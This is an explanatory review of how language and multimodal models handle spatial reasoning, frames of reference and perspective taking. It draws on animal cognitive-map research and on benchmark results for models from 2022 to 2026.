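# Spatial reasoning and cognitive maps in language and multimodal models: where they fail and what the failures show

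## Cognitive maps and the ways of testing them

A cognitive map is an internal representation of the layout of places, good enough for planning routes its owner has never travelled. The American psychologist Edward Tolman made the idea famous in 1948, after years of studying rats in mazes. Researchers now ask whether language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, have something like a map or get their answers some other way. They ask the same about multimodal models, which also take images or video. Many of the tests, and many of the difficulties in interpreting the results, come from psychology.

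### Tolman's rats

Behaviourists, who dominated American psychology when Tolman began, explained a rat's skill in a maze as a set of habits, in which a stimulus at each corner triggers a turn and food at the end strengthens the habit. Tolman's latent learning experiments were hard to explain this way. Rats explored a maze with no food in it, so nothing rewarded any turn, yet once the experimenters added food, the rats quickly found the shortest route to it. *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) traces the concept of a cognitive map to this result.

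The more famous experiment, from 1946, tested whether rats could take shortcuts. Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish trained 56 rats to cross a platform and follow a runway with several right-angled turns to a food box. They then blocked the runway and opened 18 straight paths that fanned out from the platform, one of which led almost exactly to where the food had been. Of the 53 rats that chose a path, 19 (36%) ran to the end of that one, compared with about 8% expected by chance. Tolman concluded that the rats had learned a map of the area as well as a string of turns. Philosophers and psychologists often present his 1948 article as a break with behaviourism, but *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* (Delmore, 2025) disputes this reading.

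The shortcut result has held up poorly. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) collects 47 experiments with this kind of maze, including the original, on rats, monkeys and people. Subjects preferred the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of them. In 32% they favoured a path right beside the blocked one, and in 26% they had no clear preference. Rats in the later experiments almost never ran towards a lamp, which critics had long suspected the rats of doing in 1946, when the lamp behind the food was the only light in the room.

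*Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension* (Wilson and Wilson, 2018) tested 60 human volunteers in a virtual-reality copy of the maze. Those who trained and chose without a lamp did not pick the shortcut, while those who had a lamp above the goal throughout were more likely to head the right way. Yet Duvelle and Grieves note that when everyone was asked to point at the goal afterwards, the group with the steady lamp did no better than the others. So a person can know roughly where the goal is and still not take the shortcut, and a person who does take it may only be walking towards a light. Both problems also arise when testing machines.

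Duvelle and Grieves do not think their review threatens the wider theory of cognitive maps, which rests on many other kinds of evidence. Some of that evidence comes from single nerve cells. Place cells, in the brain's hippocampus, fire when an animal is at one spot, and grid cells, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, fire at many spots that form a regular lattice across the floor. The discoverers of these cells received the Nobel Prize in 2014.

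### Remembering a route and knowing a layout

Suppose a walker goes 3 units north and then 4 units east. If she remembers only the sequence of moves, she can get home only by reversing them, going 4 units west and then 3 south, for a total of 7 units. If she knows the layout, she can place the start at (0, 0) and herself at (4, 3) and walk straight back, a distance of √(4² + 3²) = 5 units. The direction is about 37° south of due west, the angle whose tangent is 3/4. A shortcut test checks whether a navigator can find this shorter, direct route.

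The walker could also get the same 5 units in a simpler way, by keeping a running total of her movements and reversing it at the end. This is called path integration, and many animals do something like it. It gives the right distance and direction without any record of what lies where. Duvelle and Grieves list it among the rival explanations for shortcuts, and note that computer models that only add up movements can reproduce shortcuts in mazes like Tolman's.

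Wilson and Wilson describe a harder case: learn the way from *a* to *b*, and separately from *a* to *c*, then go directly from *b* to *c*. Let *a* be the walker's start and *b* her end point, and let *c* lie 4 units east and 3 south of *a*. The direct path from *b* to *c* runs 6 units due south, though she has only ever gone from one to the other by way of *a*. A running total that leads back to *a* does not yield this path. She has to hold *b* and *c* in a single set of coordinates, and that is layout knowledge proper. (Human maps are themselves distorted, and on one view people often carry a cognitive graph instead, a record of places and the links between them with no single consistent geometry.)

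Unlike a rat, a language model can be told the two legs of the walk in words and write out Pythagoras's theorem to get 5. The correct answer therefore does not show whether the model represents the start, the corner and the end point as places.

The example also shows two ways of describing where something is. An egocentric description is relative to the observer's own position and heading. When the walker stops, facing east, her starting point is behind her and to the right. If she turns to face west, it is ahead of her and to the left, although it has not moved. An allocentric description, such as "the start is 5 units south-west of the end point", relates places to their surroundings, independently of any observer. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual view that cognitive maps are allocentric. A video of a walk is egocentric, so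 making a map from it requires converting egocentric descriptions into allocentric ones.

Psychologists also distinguish spatial abilities by scale. Large-scale ability is finding one's way through a building or town, where the traveller's viewpoint changes but the surroundings don't. Typical tests ask people to point towards a landmark they cannot see, sketch a map, retrace a route or find a shortcut. Small-scale ability is imagining an object or figure being moved, turned or taken apart, and psychologists measure it mostly with paper-and-pencil tests. Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, observe that a wide range of animals show large-scale ability, while research on small-scale ability is specific to humans. The two are related, and small-scale scores may help explain why some people find their way better than others.

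An and colleagues divide spatial reasoning tasks into three kinds, according to the computation they require. The first is combining separate relations into a single arrangement (A is left of B, B is above C, so where is A relative to C?). The second is transforming a given arrangement, for instance by rotating it or viewing it from elsewhere. The third is tracking a position through a series of moves. The division is useful because a single average over all spatial reasoning tasks can hide the fact that a model does well on one kind and no better than chance on another.

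### How space reaches a model

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). A sentence such as "the bank is north of the church" fits this format easily, but a map typed as a grid of characters loses its second dimension. If each row has ten cells and ends with a line break, and every character is its own token, a cell's right-hand neighbour is the next token, while the cell directly below it comes eleven tokens later. The model has to recover the columns by counting or something equivalent. This is harder when the software that splits the text merges several characters into one token, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues chose characters for their text maps that each became a separate token in every model they tested.

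A common design for processing images cuts each picture into small square patches. At 16 by 16 pixels per patch, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. A separate part of the system, the vision encoder, turns the patches into vectors that also carry information about each patch's position, and these go into the model alongside the vectors for the words. This arrangement preserves left, right, up and down within the picture but does not directly encode depth. Two chairs whose outlines touch in a photograph may stand five metres apart, and the model has to infer this from size, overlap and perspective.

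Models usually receive video as a sample of still frames, perhaps one per second, which omits whatever happens between frames. If the camera turns a corner between two frames, the model gets two views that look unrelated and must infer the turn from whatever they have in common.

An animal feels itself turn through its muscles and inner ear, and path integration uses these signals. A language or multimodal model has no body and, in most tests, cannot control the camera. In some interactive tests, the model names an action, such as a step forward or a left turn, and receives the next view. Even then, its only information about its own movement comes from images or text. Ramakrishnan and colleagues cite developmental research that links spatial ability to moving about in the world, but leave open whether machines need this too.

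### How the tests are scored

Most tests are multiple choice, so scores have to be compared with the chance level, which is the score expected from guessing. With four options, it is 25%. An and colleagues gave small models 200 questions of each kind in each language and allowed only a single token as the answer, with no written working. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, answered 28% of the English questions about rotation and viewpoint correctly. Guessing on 200 four-option questions would score between about 19% and 31% in 95% of runs, so 28% is no evidence of ability. The same model scored 62% on keeping track of a position, which is far enough above that range to be evidence of ability.

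Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model of similar size, scored 4% or less on every kind of question in the same study. Random guessing would have scored much higher, so the model most likely didn't give its answers in the required form. If so, these scores are little evidence of how well it reasons about space.

The wrong options in a multiple-choice test also affect what it measures. Ramakrishnan and colleagues knew that models were poor at absolute measurements, so in their distance test they used wrong options with incorrect proportions between distances. A model that picks the right option may therefore have only the proportions right, for example that a church is about twice as far away as a bank.

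Navigation needs a different kind of score, since an agent can reach its goal by a good path or a dreadful one. The standard measure is SPL, success weighted by path length, which Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) proposed in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*. Every attempt earns a score between 0 and 1, and SPL is the average of these scores. The score for one attempt is

$$\text{score} = s \times \min\left(1,\ \frac{d}{t}\right)$$

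where $s$ is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, $d$ is the length of the shortest possible path from start to goal, and $t$ is the length of the path that the agent took. A failure earns nothing and a perfect path earns 1. The walker who went home by retracing 7 units, when 5 would have done, earns 5/7, or about 0.71.

Anderson and colleagues counted a run as successful only if the agent declared that it had finished and was within a set distance of the goal at that moment. Wandering past the goal without recognising it does not count as finding it. They measured the distance along walkable ground, so that a spot on the far side of a wall does not count as close. Their default limit was twice the width of the agent's body, but the limit has since varied. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026), which still calls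 SPL a key metric, gives 3 metres as typical, which is far more lenient.

SPL is a strict measure, and its inventors expected 0.5 to be a good score in complex, unfamiliar places. An agent that reaches half its goals by the shortest paths scores 0.5, but so does one that reaches every goal by paths twice as long as necessary, so the success rate should be reported alongside SPL. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) notes that SPL doesn't penalize turning on the spot. It also notes that short routes leave less room for error than long ones, which makes it unsafe to compare scores from test sets whose shortest paths differ much in length.

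Suppose a test shows an agent a route twice as long as the best one, then asks for the shortcut. An agent that copies that route step by step still scores 0.5 for path efficiency, even without a cognitive map. A path shorter than the one it was shown would be evidence of a map.

Human scores mark the upper end of the scale, but they depend on the format as much as models' scores do. In SPACE, Ramakrishnan and colleagues' test suite, people scored roughly 80% to 100% on multiple-choice questions about an environment they had seen in pictures. Their scores fell to between about 65% and 80% when the same environment was shown as a long series of character grids, because people are not used to reading a building that way. A model can therefore match people on the text version with a lower score than it would need on the picture version.

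Testing a model on text and picture versions of the same task helps separate seeing from reasoning. If a model solves a maze typed as characters but fails on a picture of the same maze, it is probably misreading the picture. This inference works only if the two versions pose the same problem. In SPACE, the picture version of the mental rotation test shows three-dimensional shapes, while the text version uses two-dimensional patterns of characters and a restricted set of rotations, so a better score on the text version may only mean that it was easier.

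## Spatial relations and frames of reference

A model judging whether "the cup is left of the plate" has to find both objects, compare their positions, and determine whose left is meant. Comparing positions in a photograph can be easy. If the cup's centre is 120 pixels from the picture's left edge and the plate's is 300, the cup is on the left for anyone looking at the picture. "In front of" is harder because the model has to infer depth. Determining whose left is meant requires a frame of reference, the set of axes that fixes what words like "left" and "in front" mean.

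### Two correct answers to one question

Suppose a viewer faces north and looks at a parked car facing her. A red ball lies 2 metres west of the car and a blue ball 2 metres east of it. In English, either ball can be described as left of the car. The red ball is left of the car from where the viewer stands, while the blue ball is on the driver's left because the car faces south.

Let $h = (h_x, h_y)$ be the direction in which the viewer or the car faces, and let $d = (d_x, d_y)$ be the step from the car to the ball, with $x$ running east and $y$ north. The ball is on the left when

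$$h_x d_y - h_y d_x > 0$$

For the red ball, $d = (-2, 0)$. The viewer's heading is (0, 1), which gives 0 × 0 − 1 × (−2) = 2, so the ball is on the left. The car's heading is (0, −1), which gives −2, so the ball is on the right. The two calculations differ only in the heading, but to get the car's heading from a photograph, a model must identify which end is the front.

The viewer could also say that the red ball is west of the car, which stays true whichever way she or the car faces. *Visual Spatial Reasoning* (Liu, Emerson and Collier, 2022) follows the linguist Stephen Levinson, who studied more than forty languages and concluded that their frames of reference fall into these three types: the viewer's (relative), the object's (intrinsic) and the environment's (absolute). English speakers rarely use the environment's frame for small scenes, so the tests below mostly concern the other two.

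### Early tests, 2022 to 2024

Liu and colleagues matched 6,940 photographs with captions such as "The potted plant is at the right side of the bench", producing 10,972 pairs. A model had to label each caption true or false for its photograph. To avoid trivial captions, they showed annotators two photographs of the same pair of objects and had them pick a relation that held in only one. The set covers 66 relations. Two people who labelled 500 examples averaged 95.4%, while guessing would score about 50%. LXMERT and ViLT, two models of the time that the researchers trained on part of the set, scored 70.1% and 69.3%. VisualBERT, which receives no explicit information about where things are in the picture, scored 55.2%.

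A caption counted as true if it was correct in either the viewer's or the object's frame of reference. In one photograph, a plant stands to the left of a bench as the viewer sees it, but on the bench's own right. All three trained models wrongly labelled the caption false.

Confusion about frames cannot explain the whole gap, though. Only 11% of the true left/right captions depended on the object's frame to be true, and the false captions were false in both frames. A model that reliably compared horizontal positions in the picture would therefore have got 89% of the true captions and all of the false ones right. ViLT scored 54.2% on the left/right captions, so it was probably failing at something more basic than the choice of frame. Training it first to recognise which frame a caption used raised its score slightly, to 59.2%.

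A model can also do well on such tests by guessing the most common arrangement. Mugs usually stand on tables, so "on" is a good guess even without the picture. GPT-1, a text-only model from 2018, scored 27 points above chance on an older set of spatial questions about pictures. To prevent this, Kamath, Hessel and Chang, in *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (2023), took their own photographs. Their What'sUp test has 820 photographs, in sets of four that show the same two objects in different arrangements, such as a mug on a table, under it, to its left and to its right. For each photograph, the model chooses among four captions that differ only in the preposition.

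People got all of a sample of 100 right. The best of 18 models, a version of BLIP trained to answer questions about pictures, scored 47.8%, where guessing would score 25%. The same model came close to human scores on a popular general test of such questions. Two versions of CLIP, a widely used OpenAI model that rates how well a caption fits a picture, scored 31.0% and 26.1%. Some models chose the same one or two prepositions for every photograph.

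Kamath and colleagues also examined CLIP's image vectors. If CLIP represented "on" and "under" in a general way, then taking the vector for a mug on a table, subtracting the one for a mug under it and adding the one for a bowl under it should give a vector close to the one for a bowl on a table. Averaged over four CLIP-type models, this worked 9% of the time, worse than picking one of the four bowl pictures at random. The same sum with colours instead of prepositions (a red mug, a yellow mug, a yellow bowl) worked 61% of the time.

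By 2024, larger models that could chat about pictures still struggled with simple perception. *BLINK* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) turned 14 standard computer-vision tasks into 3,807 multiple-choice questions, nearly all of which people can answer at a glance. People averaged 95.70%, while GPT-4V, OpenAI's multimodal model, averaged 51.26%, about 13 points above chance. These averages include non-spatial tasks, such as those about art styles or faked photographs. The spatial-relation questions came from Visual Spatial Reasoning. In another task, the model had to tell which of two marked points was nearer the camera. A specialised vision program beat GPT-4V by 38.7 points on this task, so the pictures contained information that GPT-4V failed to extract or use.

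### Why training on captions fell short

CLIP and similar models train on large batches of pictures and captions from the web. The model has to match each picture with its own caption, so it learns the details that distinguish the captions in a batch. A batch of 32,000 pairs may include several kinds of dog, and a model that can recognise a Bernese mountain dog will make fewer mistakes. But the batch will hardly ever contain both "a dog under a table" and "a dog on a table". Kamath and colleagues suggest that a model can therefore ignore where the dog is and still do well in training.

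The captions are also a poor source of spatial language. In LAION-2B, a very large collection of this kind, only 0.2% of captions contain prepositions such as "under" or "left of" in a spatial sense. People tend to leave out obvious relations, such as a house being above the water. When they do write "left", they may mean the viewer's left or the left of a person in the picture, and the collection follows no single convention.

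Kamath and colleagues found that better captions mostly didn't fix the problem, so these are probably not the only causes. Further training on four million LAION captions with prepositions raised one version of CLIP from 31.0% to 33.1% on What'sUp. When they also gave each picture a false caption with the opposite preposition, so that training directly rewarded telling the two apart, the score fell to 29.3% and the model could not fit even its training data. NegCLIP, a version trained on captions with shuffled word order, scored 34.4%, so insensitivity to word order isn't the whole explanation either. The models that did best on average without extra training had learned from boxes drawn around individual objects, which suggests that labels tied to places in the picture matter more than extra captions.

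One result does support the rarity explanation. The word "background" appears in 0.84% of LAION captions, four times as often as all the studied prepositions combined. When two CLIP models had to decide which of two objects was "behind" the other, they were right 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. When the captions described one object as "in the background", they were right 67% of the time. So the models had some information about depth, and they used it better when the wording was more common.

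### Which frame models adopt

Most tests count only one answer as right, so they cannot distinguish a model that misjudges positions from one that uses a different frame. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test called COMFORT to separate the two. Its rendered scenes show a ball circling another object in steps of 10°, giving 36 pictures per circle. For each picture, the model answers a question such as "Is the ball to the left of the car?" When the other object has a clear front, as a car, dog or chair does, the scene also includes a person, which adds a third possible frame, the listener's.

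They also used scenes with two balls, a red one circling a blue one. A ball has no front, so a speaker who says "in front of the blue ball" has to project axes onto it, and languages do this differently:

| Convention | Red ball between the viewer and the blue ball | Red ball on the viewer's left |
|---|---|---|
| English | in front of the blue ball | left of the blue ball |
| Hausa | behind the blue ball | left of the blue ball |
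| Tamil | in front of the blue ball | right of the blue ball |

English speakers treat the blue ball as if it faced them but keep their own left and right. Hausa speakers usually apply their own axes to the ball unchanged, so its front is the far side. Tamil speakers rotate the axes 180 degrees, as if the ball were a person facing them, so left and right are also swapped.

To find out which frame a model was using, Lee and colleagues compared its answers with what each frame predicts. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the ball's actual direction and the direction named in the question. In their smoother version of the prediction, the probability of a "yes" should be

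$$\lambda(\theta) = \frac{\cos\theta + 1}{2}$$

which is 1 when the ball is exactly to the left, 0.5 when it is a quarter-turn away and 0 when it is exactly to the right. They rescaled each model's probability of answering "yes" and measured its typical distance from this curve, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and random answers score about 46.

When the question named no frame of reference, six of the nine models preferred the viewer's frame, as English speakers do. OpenAI's GPT-4o had an error of 35.1 when scored against the viewer's frame, 50.9 against the object's and 51.3 against the listener's. InternLM-XComposer2, an open model, had a clearer preference, with errors of 15.8, 54.3 and 51.4. The remaining three models, all from the BLIP family, had no clear preference and often reported objects that weren't in the scene.

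Naming a frame made little difference. When the question began "From the camera's viewpoint", GPT-4o was right 78.3% of the time and InternLM-XComposer2 85.6%. With the car's viewpoint or the listener's, every model fell to around 50%, which is chance level. That need not mean that the models were guessing. In these pictures the car and the listener both face sideways, so their axes are at right angles to the camera's, and a model that kept answering from the camera's viewpoint would also be right half the time. Asking for another frame moved the models' probabilities only slightly towards it, which fits a stubborn habit better than guessing. (Working out what another observer can see is a related but harder task.)

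The models were also inconsistent within the frame they preferred. If one ball is left of another, it is not right of it, so the probabilities of answering "yes" to "Is it left?" and "Is it right?" should add up to 1. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4o did not do significantly better than random answers on this measure. Most models handled left and right better than front and behind, which would be expected if they relied on positions in the flat picture. GPT-4o's answers about "behind" became erratic when one ball was directly behind the other, which should be the clearest case.

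Lee and colleagues then translated the questions to test GPT-4o in 109 languages, including English. Its answers were closer to the English convention than to the local one in both Tamil (40.4 against 55.2) and Hausa (41.0 against 53.0). GPT-4o seems to have applied the English convention in both languages. The evidence is limited because the translations came from Google's software and the pictures showed only four directions. Hausa also allows the English reading of "in front", but Hausa speakers generally prefer the Hausa reading and may find the English one confusing. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores do not describe current systems.

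### Text scenes and pictures in 2026

The best models now make few mistakes about spatial relations when a scene is described in text. In *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs* (June 2026), Snap reports how 16 models did on an 80-question text benchmark of the three-dimensional reasoning that augmented-reality software needs. Nine models correctly answered every question about how objects relate to one another. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, with 75 correct answers (93.8%), and all five of its mistakes were among the 12 questions on vectors. Snap gives no human score.

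Many of the remaining mistakes were about left and right. In one question, models had to find the direction in which a game character moves when it steps to its left. Suppose $x$ points right, $y$ points up, and the character looks along negative $z$. The cross product (an operation that produces a vector at right angles to two others) of "up" and "forward" is then (−1, 0, 0), which is left. Swapping the two vectors gives (1, 0, 0), which is right. All 16 models failed this question, and most used the wrong order on questions of this type. Some failures occurred because models left out operations or a final answer line that the scoring required, so the count overstates how often they confused left with right.

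In earlier runs, Snap found that letting models write more text to themselves before answering (a larger reasoning budget) did not help. Two models stayed at 90.0%, and two others lost 2 points, a difference of only a question or two. More reasoning does little to help a model that starts from the wrong convention.

Pictures are still much harder for models. *BabyVision* (2026) consists of visual tasks that young children can solve with little language. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7 on it and adults scored 94.1. He also cites SpatiaLab, a test on ordinary real-world pictures, where GPT-5-mini scored 41% and people scored 65%. Neither model is among the strongest of autumn 2026, and SpatiaLab's questions were evidently hard for people too.

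Newer models have been tested on Humanity's Sixth Sense, a set of 522 questions about images and video clips that the company Elorian built with Scale AI. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), published on 8 October, reports overall scores of 93.1% for people and 53.6% for GPT-6 Astra, the best model. Much of the test concerns time, social understanding and context. On the part about physical and spatial logic, which covers what fits, what is within reach and what someone else can see, people scored 94.9%, GPT-6 Astra 53.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 44.9%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 26.3%, so the gap is closing quickly. Answers are free text and earn credit only if they meet every point on a list, so low scores here are not comparable with those on multiple-choice tests.

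One of Elorian's published examples is a picture of a striped flag against an open sky, with the question of which way the wind is blowing. The right answer is towards the camera. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered, on all three attempts, that it blows from right to left across the picture. They gave a direction within the flat image, but the question required judging depth. Elorian probably chose its examples because the models failed them, so the examples do not show how common this mistake is.

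Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each scored 88.8% on Snap's text questions, but 37.1% and 31.6% on the physical and spatial part of Elorian's Humanity's Sixth Sense. The two tests pose different problems, so the medium cannot account for the whole difference. But a text question can name the objects, give their coordinates and state which way the axes run, leaving only arithmetic. With a photograph, the model has to find the objects, estimate their depth and orientation, and choose a frame before comparing anything. Snap's text questions also became harder when the model had to do more of this work. When models had to find the relevant objects in a long scene description and move only those needed to stop a menu's parts from overlapping, five of six failed, often by putting something at the wrong depth.

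A model may contain spatial information that it fails to use. *EgoProx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on video from head-mounted cameras, with questions about where things are relative to the wearer. When asked which direction the wearer should go to reach an object seen earlier, people scored 63.15% and GPT-5 scored 34.55%, with chance at 20%. Li and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 800 questions about where the wearer would look or turn next, leaving its vision encoder unchanged. Its score on a different task, estimating the distance and angle of the wearer's next interaction with an object, rose from 38.63% to 64.93%.

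They conclude that the model already had the spatial knowledge and needed only to learn to apply it. The size of the gain from so few examples supports this. So does the fact that the encoder was unchanged, since it must already have been passing on usable information about position. But the same automated process produced the training and test questions, so the model may also have learned which distances and angles tend to be correct answers. Its score on the matching questions about relative direction, such as left or right, rose much less, from 34.34% to 39.11%.

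## Taking another viewpoint

Perspective taking is working out what is visible, or where things are, from a position other than one's own. Psychologists divide it into two levels. Level 1 is working out whether another person can see something, such as whether a woman across the table can see a cup behind the teapot. Level 2 is working out how things look from her position, or which side of her they are on. A 6 on a sheet of paper between her and the viewer looks like a 9 to her, and a cup on the viewer's left is on her right. Leonard and Murray (2026), in *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models*, report that children manage level 1 at about two years old and begin to manage level 2 at about four, then keep improving at it into adolescence.

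Level 1 only requires checking whether anything blocks the straight line from her eyes to the cup, while level 2 requires turning the whole scene to match the direction she is facing.

### Calculating the view from elsewhere

Take a map seen from above, with $x$ pointing right and $y$ pointing up. An observer stands at (4, 4) and faces a tree at (4, 1), and an apple lies at (6, 4). The first step is to subtract her position from everything else, which puts the tree at (0, −3) and the apple at (2, 0). Her heading, as a step one unit long, is therefore $h = (0, -1)$. The second step is to rotate the scene until her heading points up. For an object at $d = (d_x, d_y)$ after the subtraction, this gives the left-or-right formula from the car example with its sign reversed, and a second formula for what lies ahead:

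$$\text{right} = h_y d_x - h_x d_y, \qquad \text{forward} = h_x d_x + h_y d_y$$

For the apple, "right" is (−1) × 2 − 0 × 0 = −2 and "forward" is 0 × 2 + (−1) × 0 = 0, so the apple is 2 units away, at 90 degrees to her left.

On the map, though, the apple is to her right. A model that subtracts her position but skips the rotation will answer "right". This is egocentric bias, the tendency to answer from one's own viewpoint (here the picture's) when the question concerns someone else's. A biased model does well when the observer faces the same way as the viewer, but when she faces the opposite way, it gets left and right wrong nearly every time, so its score drops far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

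When the observer faces the opposite way, the rotation only swaps left with right and front with behind, so a model can answer correctly by swapping the words, without rotating anything. This fails at a quarter-turn. If the observer at (4, 4) turns to face east, her heading becomes (1, 0), and the apple has a "right" of 0 and a "forward" of 2. It is straight ahead of her, so "right" and "left" are both wrong.

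### Whether someone else can see it

Linsley, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *The 3D-PC*, tested level 1 perspective-taking on realistic pictures. They reconstructed 3D scenes from videos of everyday objects, placed a green camera and a red ball in each scene, and rendered it from many positions. They then asked, about the same pictures, whether the camera was closer to the viewer than the ball (depth order) and whether the camera could "see" the ball (perspective).

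People had three seconds per picture and got 74.7% right on depth and 86.8% on perspective. The 327 neural networks did better on depth than on perspective. For most of them, Linsley and colleagues trained a probe (a small classifier) on the network's internal summary of each picture. On depth, 15 networks were within the human range and three did better than people. On perspective, the best network scored 53.8%. Three chatbots of the time were given the same instructions and examples as the people, and scored 52% (ChatGPT4 and Gemini) and 50% (Claude 3) on perspective. With only 94 test pictures, these four perspective scores are all within the range expected from guessing.

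The networks might have done poorly only because they hadn't been trained for the task, so Linsley and colleagues trained 317 of them on 7,480 pictures. Four then matched human accuracy on the perspective question. To test what the networks had learned, the researchers made new pictures in which the camera and the ball moved step by step across the scene, with an object blocking the line between them for part of the way. People still got 87% right, though only three took part, while the best network fell to 66%.

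Maps of which parts of each picture influenced the decisions showed that the networks had located the camera and the ball. Linsley and colleagues conclude that the networks relied on features such as the size and position of the two objects, and never learned to check the line between them. The researchers could not identify the exact features. Still, the drop shows that a network can reach human accuracy on a level 1 test without working out what is visible.

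### Acting on what someone else can see

A person who knows what someone else can see may still fail to use that knowledge. Psychologists study this with the Director Task, which Boaz Keysar and colleagues introduced in 2000. A participant and a "director" sit on opposite sides of a grid of slots, some of which the director cannot see into. If the director asks for "the small candle" and the smallest candle is hidden from the director, the participant should pick the smallest one that both can see, but adults sometimes reach for the hidden one.

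Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, gave a version of this task to four OpenAI models. One of them, o3, reasons in writing before it answers. When a request identified an item by its position from the director's side, o3 was right about 97% of the time if no hidden object fitted the description, but about 37% of the time if one did. The pattern was similar when the grid was presented as text, so misreading the picture cannot be the main cause.

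Newer models made the same error in a simpler version of the task. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed nine models a table with blocks on it and a partition that hid one block from the director. Without written reasoning, the models correctly listed the blocks the director could see 71.3% of the time, but they moved the right block only 12.0% of the time and the hidden one 77.8% of the time. Gemini 3.0 Pro moved the right block in all 12 scenes, Claude Opus 4.7 in one, and the other seven models, including GPT-5.5, in none. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which adults reached for the hidden object 24% of the time and six-year-olds 52%.

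When the models first had to say what the director could see, the share of correct moves rose from 12.0% to 59.3%. But prompting models to work out another viewpoint does not always make them use it. *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite effect in a very similar task. Its 160 scenes also had a partition, which hid the largest block from the director, who said "move the largest block". Without the extra question, five of six GPT models chose the hidden block at most 7% of the time. With it, all six chose the hidden block 12 to 88 percentage points more often, even though they mostly listed the visible blocks correctly.

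The effect depended on how the researchers worded the request. In the three GPT models they tested both ways, the extra question changed errors by at most 3.6 points when they asked which block the director *meant*, but raised them by 49 to 88 points when they asked which block the model *would move*. Guo and colleagues suggest that asking about the director's view leads models to treat the next question as about their own view. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the director did not know about the hidden blocks and so could not be referring to them, fewer than 1% of replies gave a correct list but the wrong block.

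A wrong move in the Director Task is therefore weak evidence about spatial ability, since the model may have located everything correctly but misunderstood the request. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the study, chose the hidden block in only 2 of 800 replies, though Guo and colleagues tested it only with the extra question.

### Telling which way things face

The level 2 calculation needs the observer's heading, which can itself be hard to read from a picture. In pilot runs by Prunty and colleagues, models could not tell which way a person seen from above was facing, so the researchers drew an arrow on the floor to show it.

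Tasnim, Nichols and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Orienting*, tested this skill in 24 models using 33,656 multiple-choice questions about 13,652 real and computer-generated images. Coarse questions ask for a category, such as whether a car faces towards the camera or away from it. Fine-grained questions ask for an amount, such as the angle between the car and the camera. The best averages were 54.2% on the coarse questions and 45.0% on the fine-grained ones, compared with about 26% and 17% for guessing.

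Models scored about 25% lower on questions that required a viewpoint other than the camera's, such as whether two objects face each other. They also did better on people and animals than on furniture and containers. Tasnim and colleagues think this is because models rely on cues such as faces. If so, a model could do well when the other observer is a person but badly when asked which side of a chair is its left.

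Fourteen experts answered a sample of 700 questions, and the best model trailed them by roughly 20 points. These questions had only three options, so the human scores cannot be compared with the 54.2%. The newest systems tested were small ones such as GPT-5-mini, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of autumn 2026. The weakness can be reduced with training, since a small Qwen model gained about 40 points on questions it had not seen after further training on 27,000 others.

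### Errors as the angle grows

People take longer to answer level 2 questions the more the other person's heading differs from their own, but the angle makes little difference for level 1 questions. Leonard and Murray cite experiments that Surtees, Apperly and Samson published in 2013 for both findings, and Prunty and colleagues add that adults stay accurate at all angles. A common explanation for the delay is that people imagine themselves turning into the other position, and a larger turn takes longer.

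To see how angle affects models, Prunty and colleagues used overhead pictures of a person standing in a room with a letter or number on the floor. The person could face in any direction. Level 1 questions were about whether the person could see the symbol, and level 2 questions were about whether it was on the person's left or right and how it looked from where the person stood. In the hardest version, there were two symbols on the floor, and the task was to say how the one on the person's left or right looked to that person. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models, by the angle between the person's heading and the viewer's.

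| Question | Model | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the person see it? | o4-mini | 99 | 81 | 83 | 98 |
| What does the person see? | GPT-4o-mini | 82 | 51 | 21 | 7 |
| Is it on the person's left or right? | GPT-4o | 78 | 59 | 44 | 19 |
| Is it on the person's left or right? | o3 | 61 | 56 | 50 | 66 |
| What does the person see on that side? | o3 | 77 | 52 | 27 | 31 |

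GPT-4o's scores on left and right are close to what egocentric bias predicts. They are high when the person and the viewer face the same way, about 50% when their directions differ by roughly a right angle, and 19% when the person faces the viewer, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

The models that reason in writing, o3 and o4-mini, showed a different pattern on level 2 questions. They tended to do best when the two headings were the same or opposite and worst in between. Prunty and colleagues think the models were swapping left with right, or turning a 6 into a 9, whenever the person faced the viewer. This would explain why their accuracy recovers at angles where people are slowest. The swap was no longer enough when the models had to work out both the correct side and how the symbol looked, and o3 then scored 31% at the widest angles.

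The comparison with people is indirect because it sets their response times against models' accuracy scores, but it does show that models and people find different angles hard. A person who mentally rotates the scene has to turn it further for 180 degrees than for 90. A model that swaps words has an easy rule for 180 degrees but none for 90.

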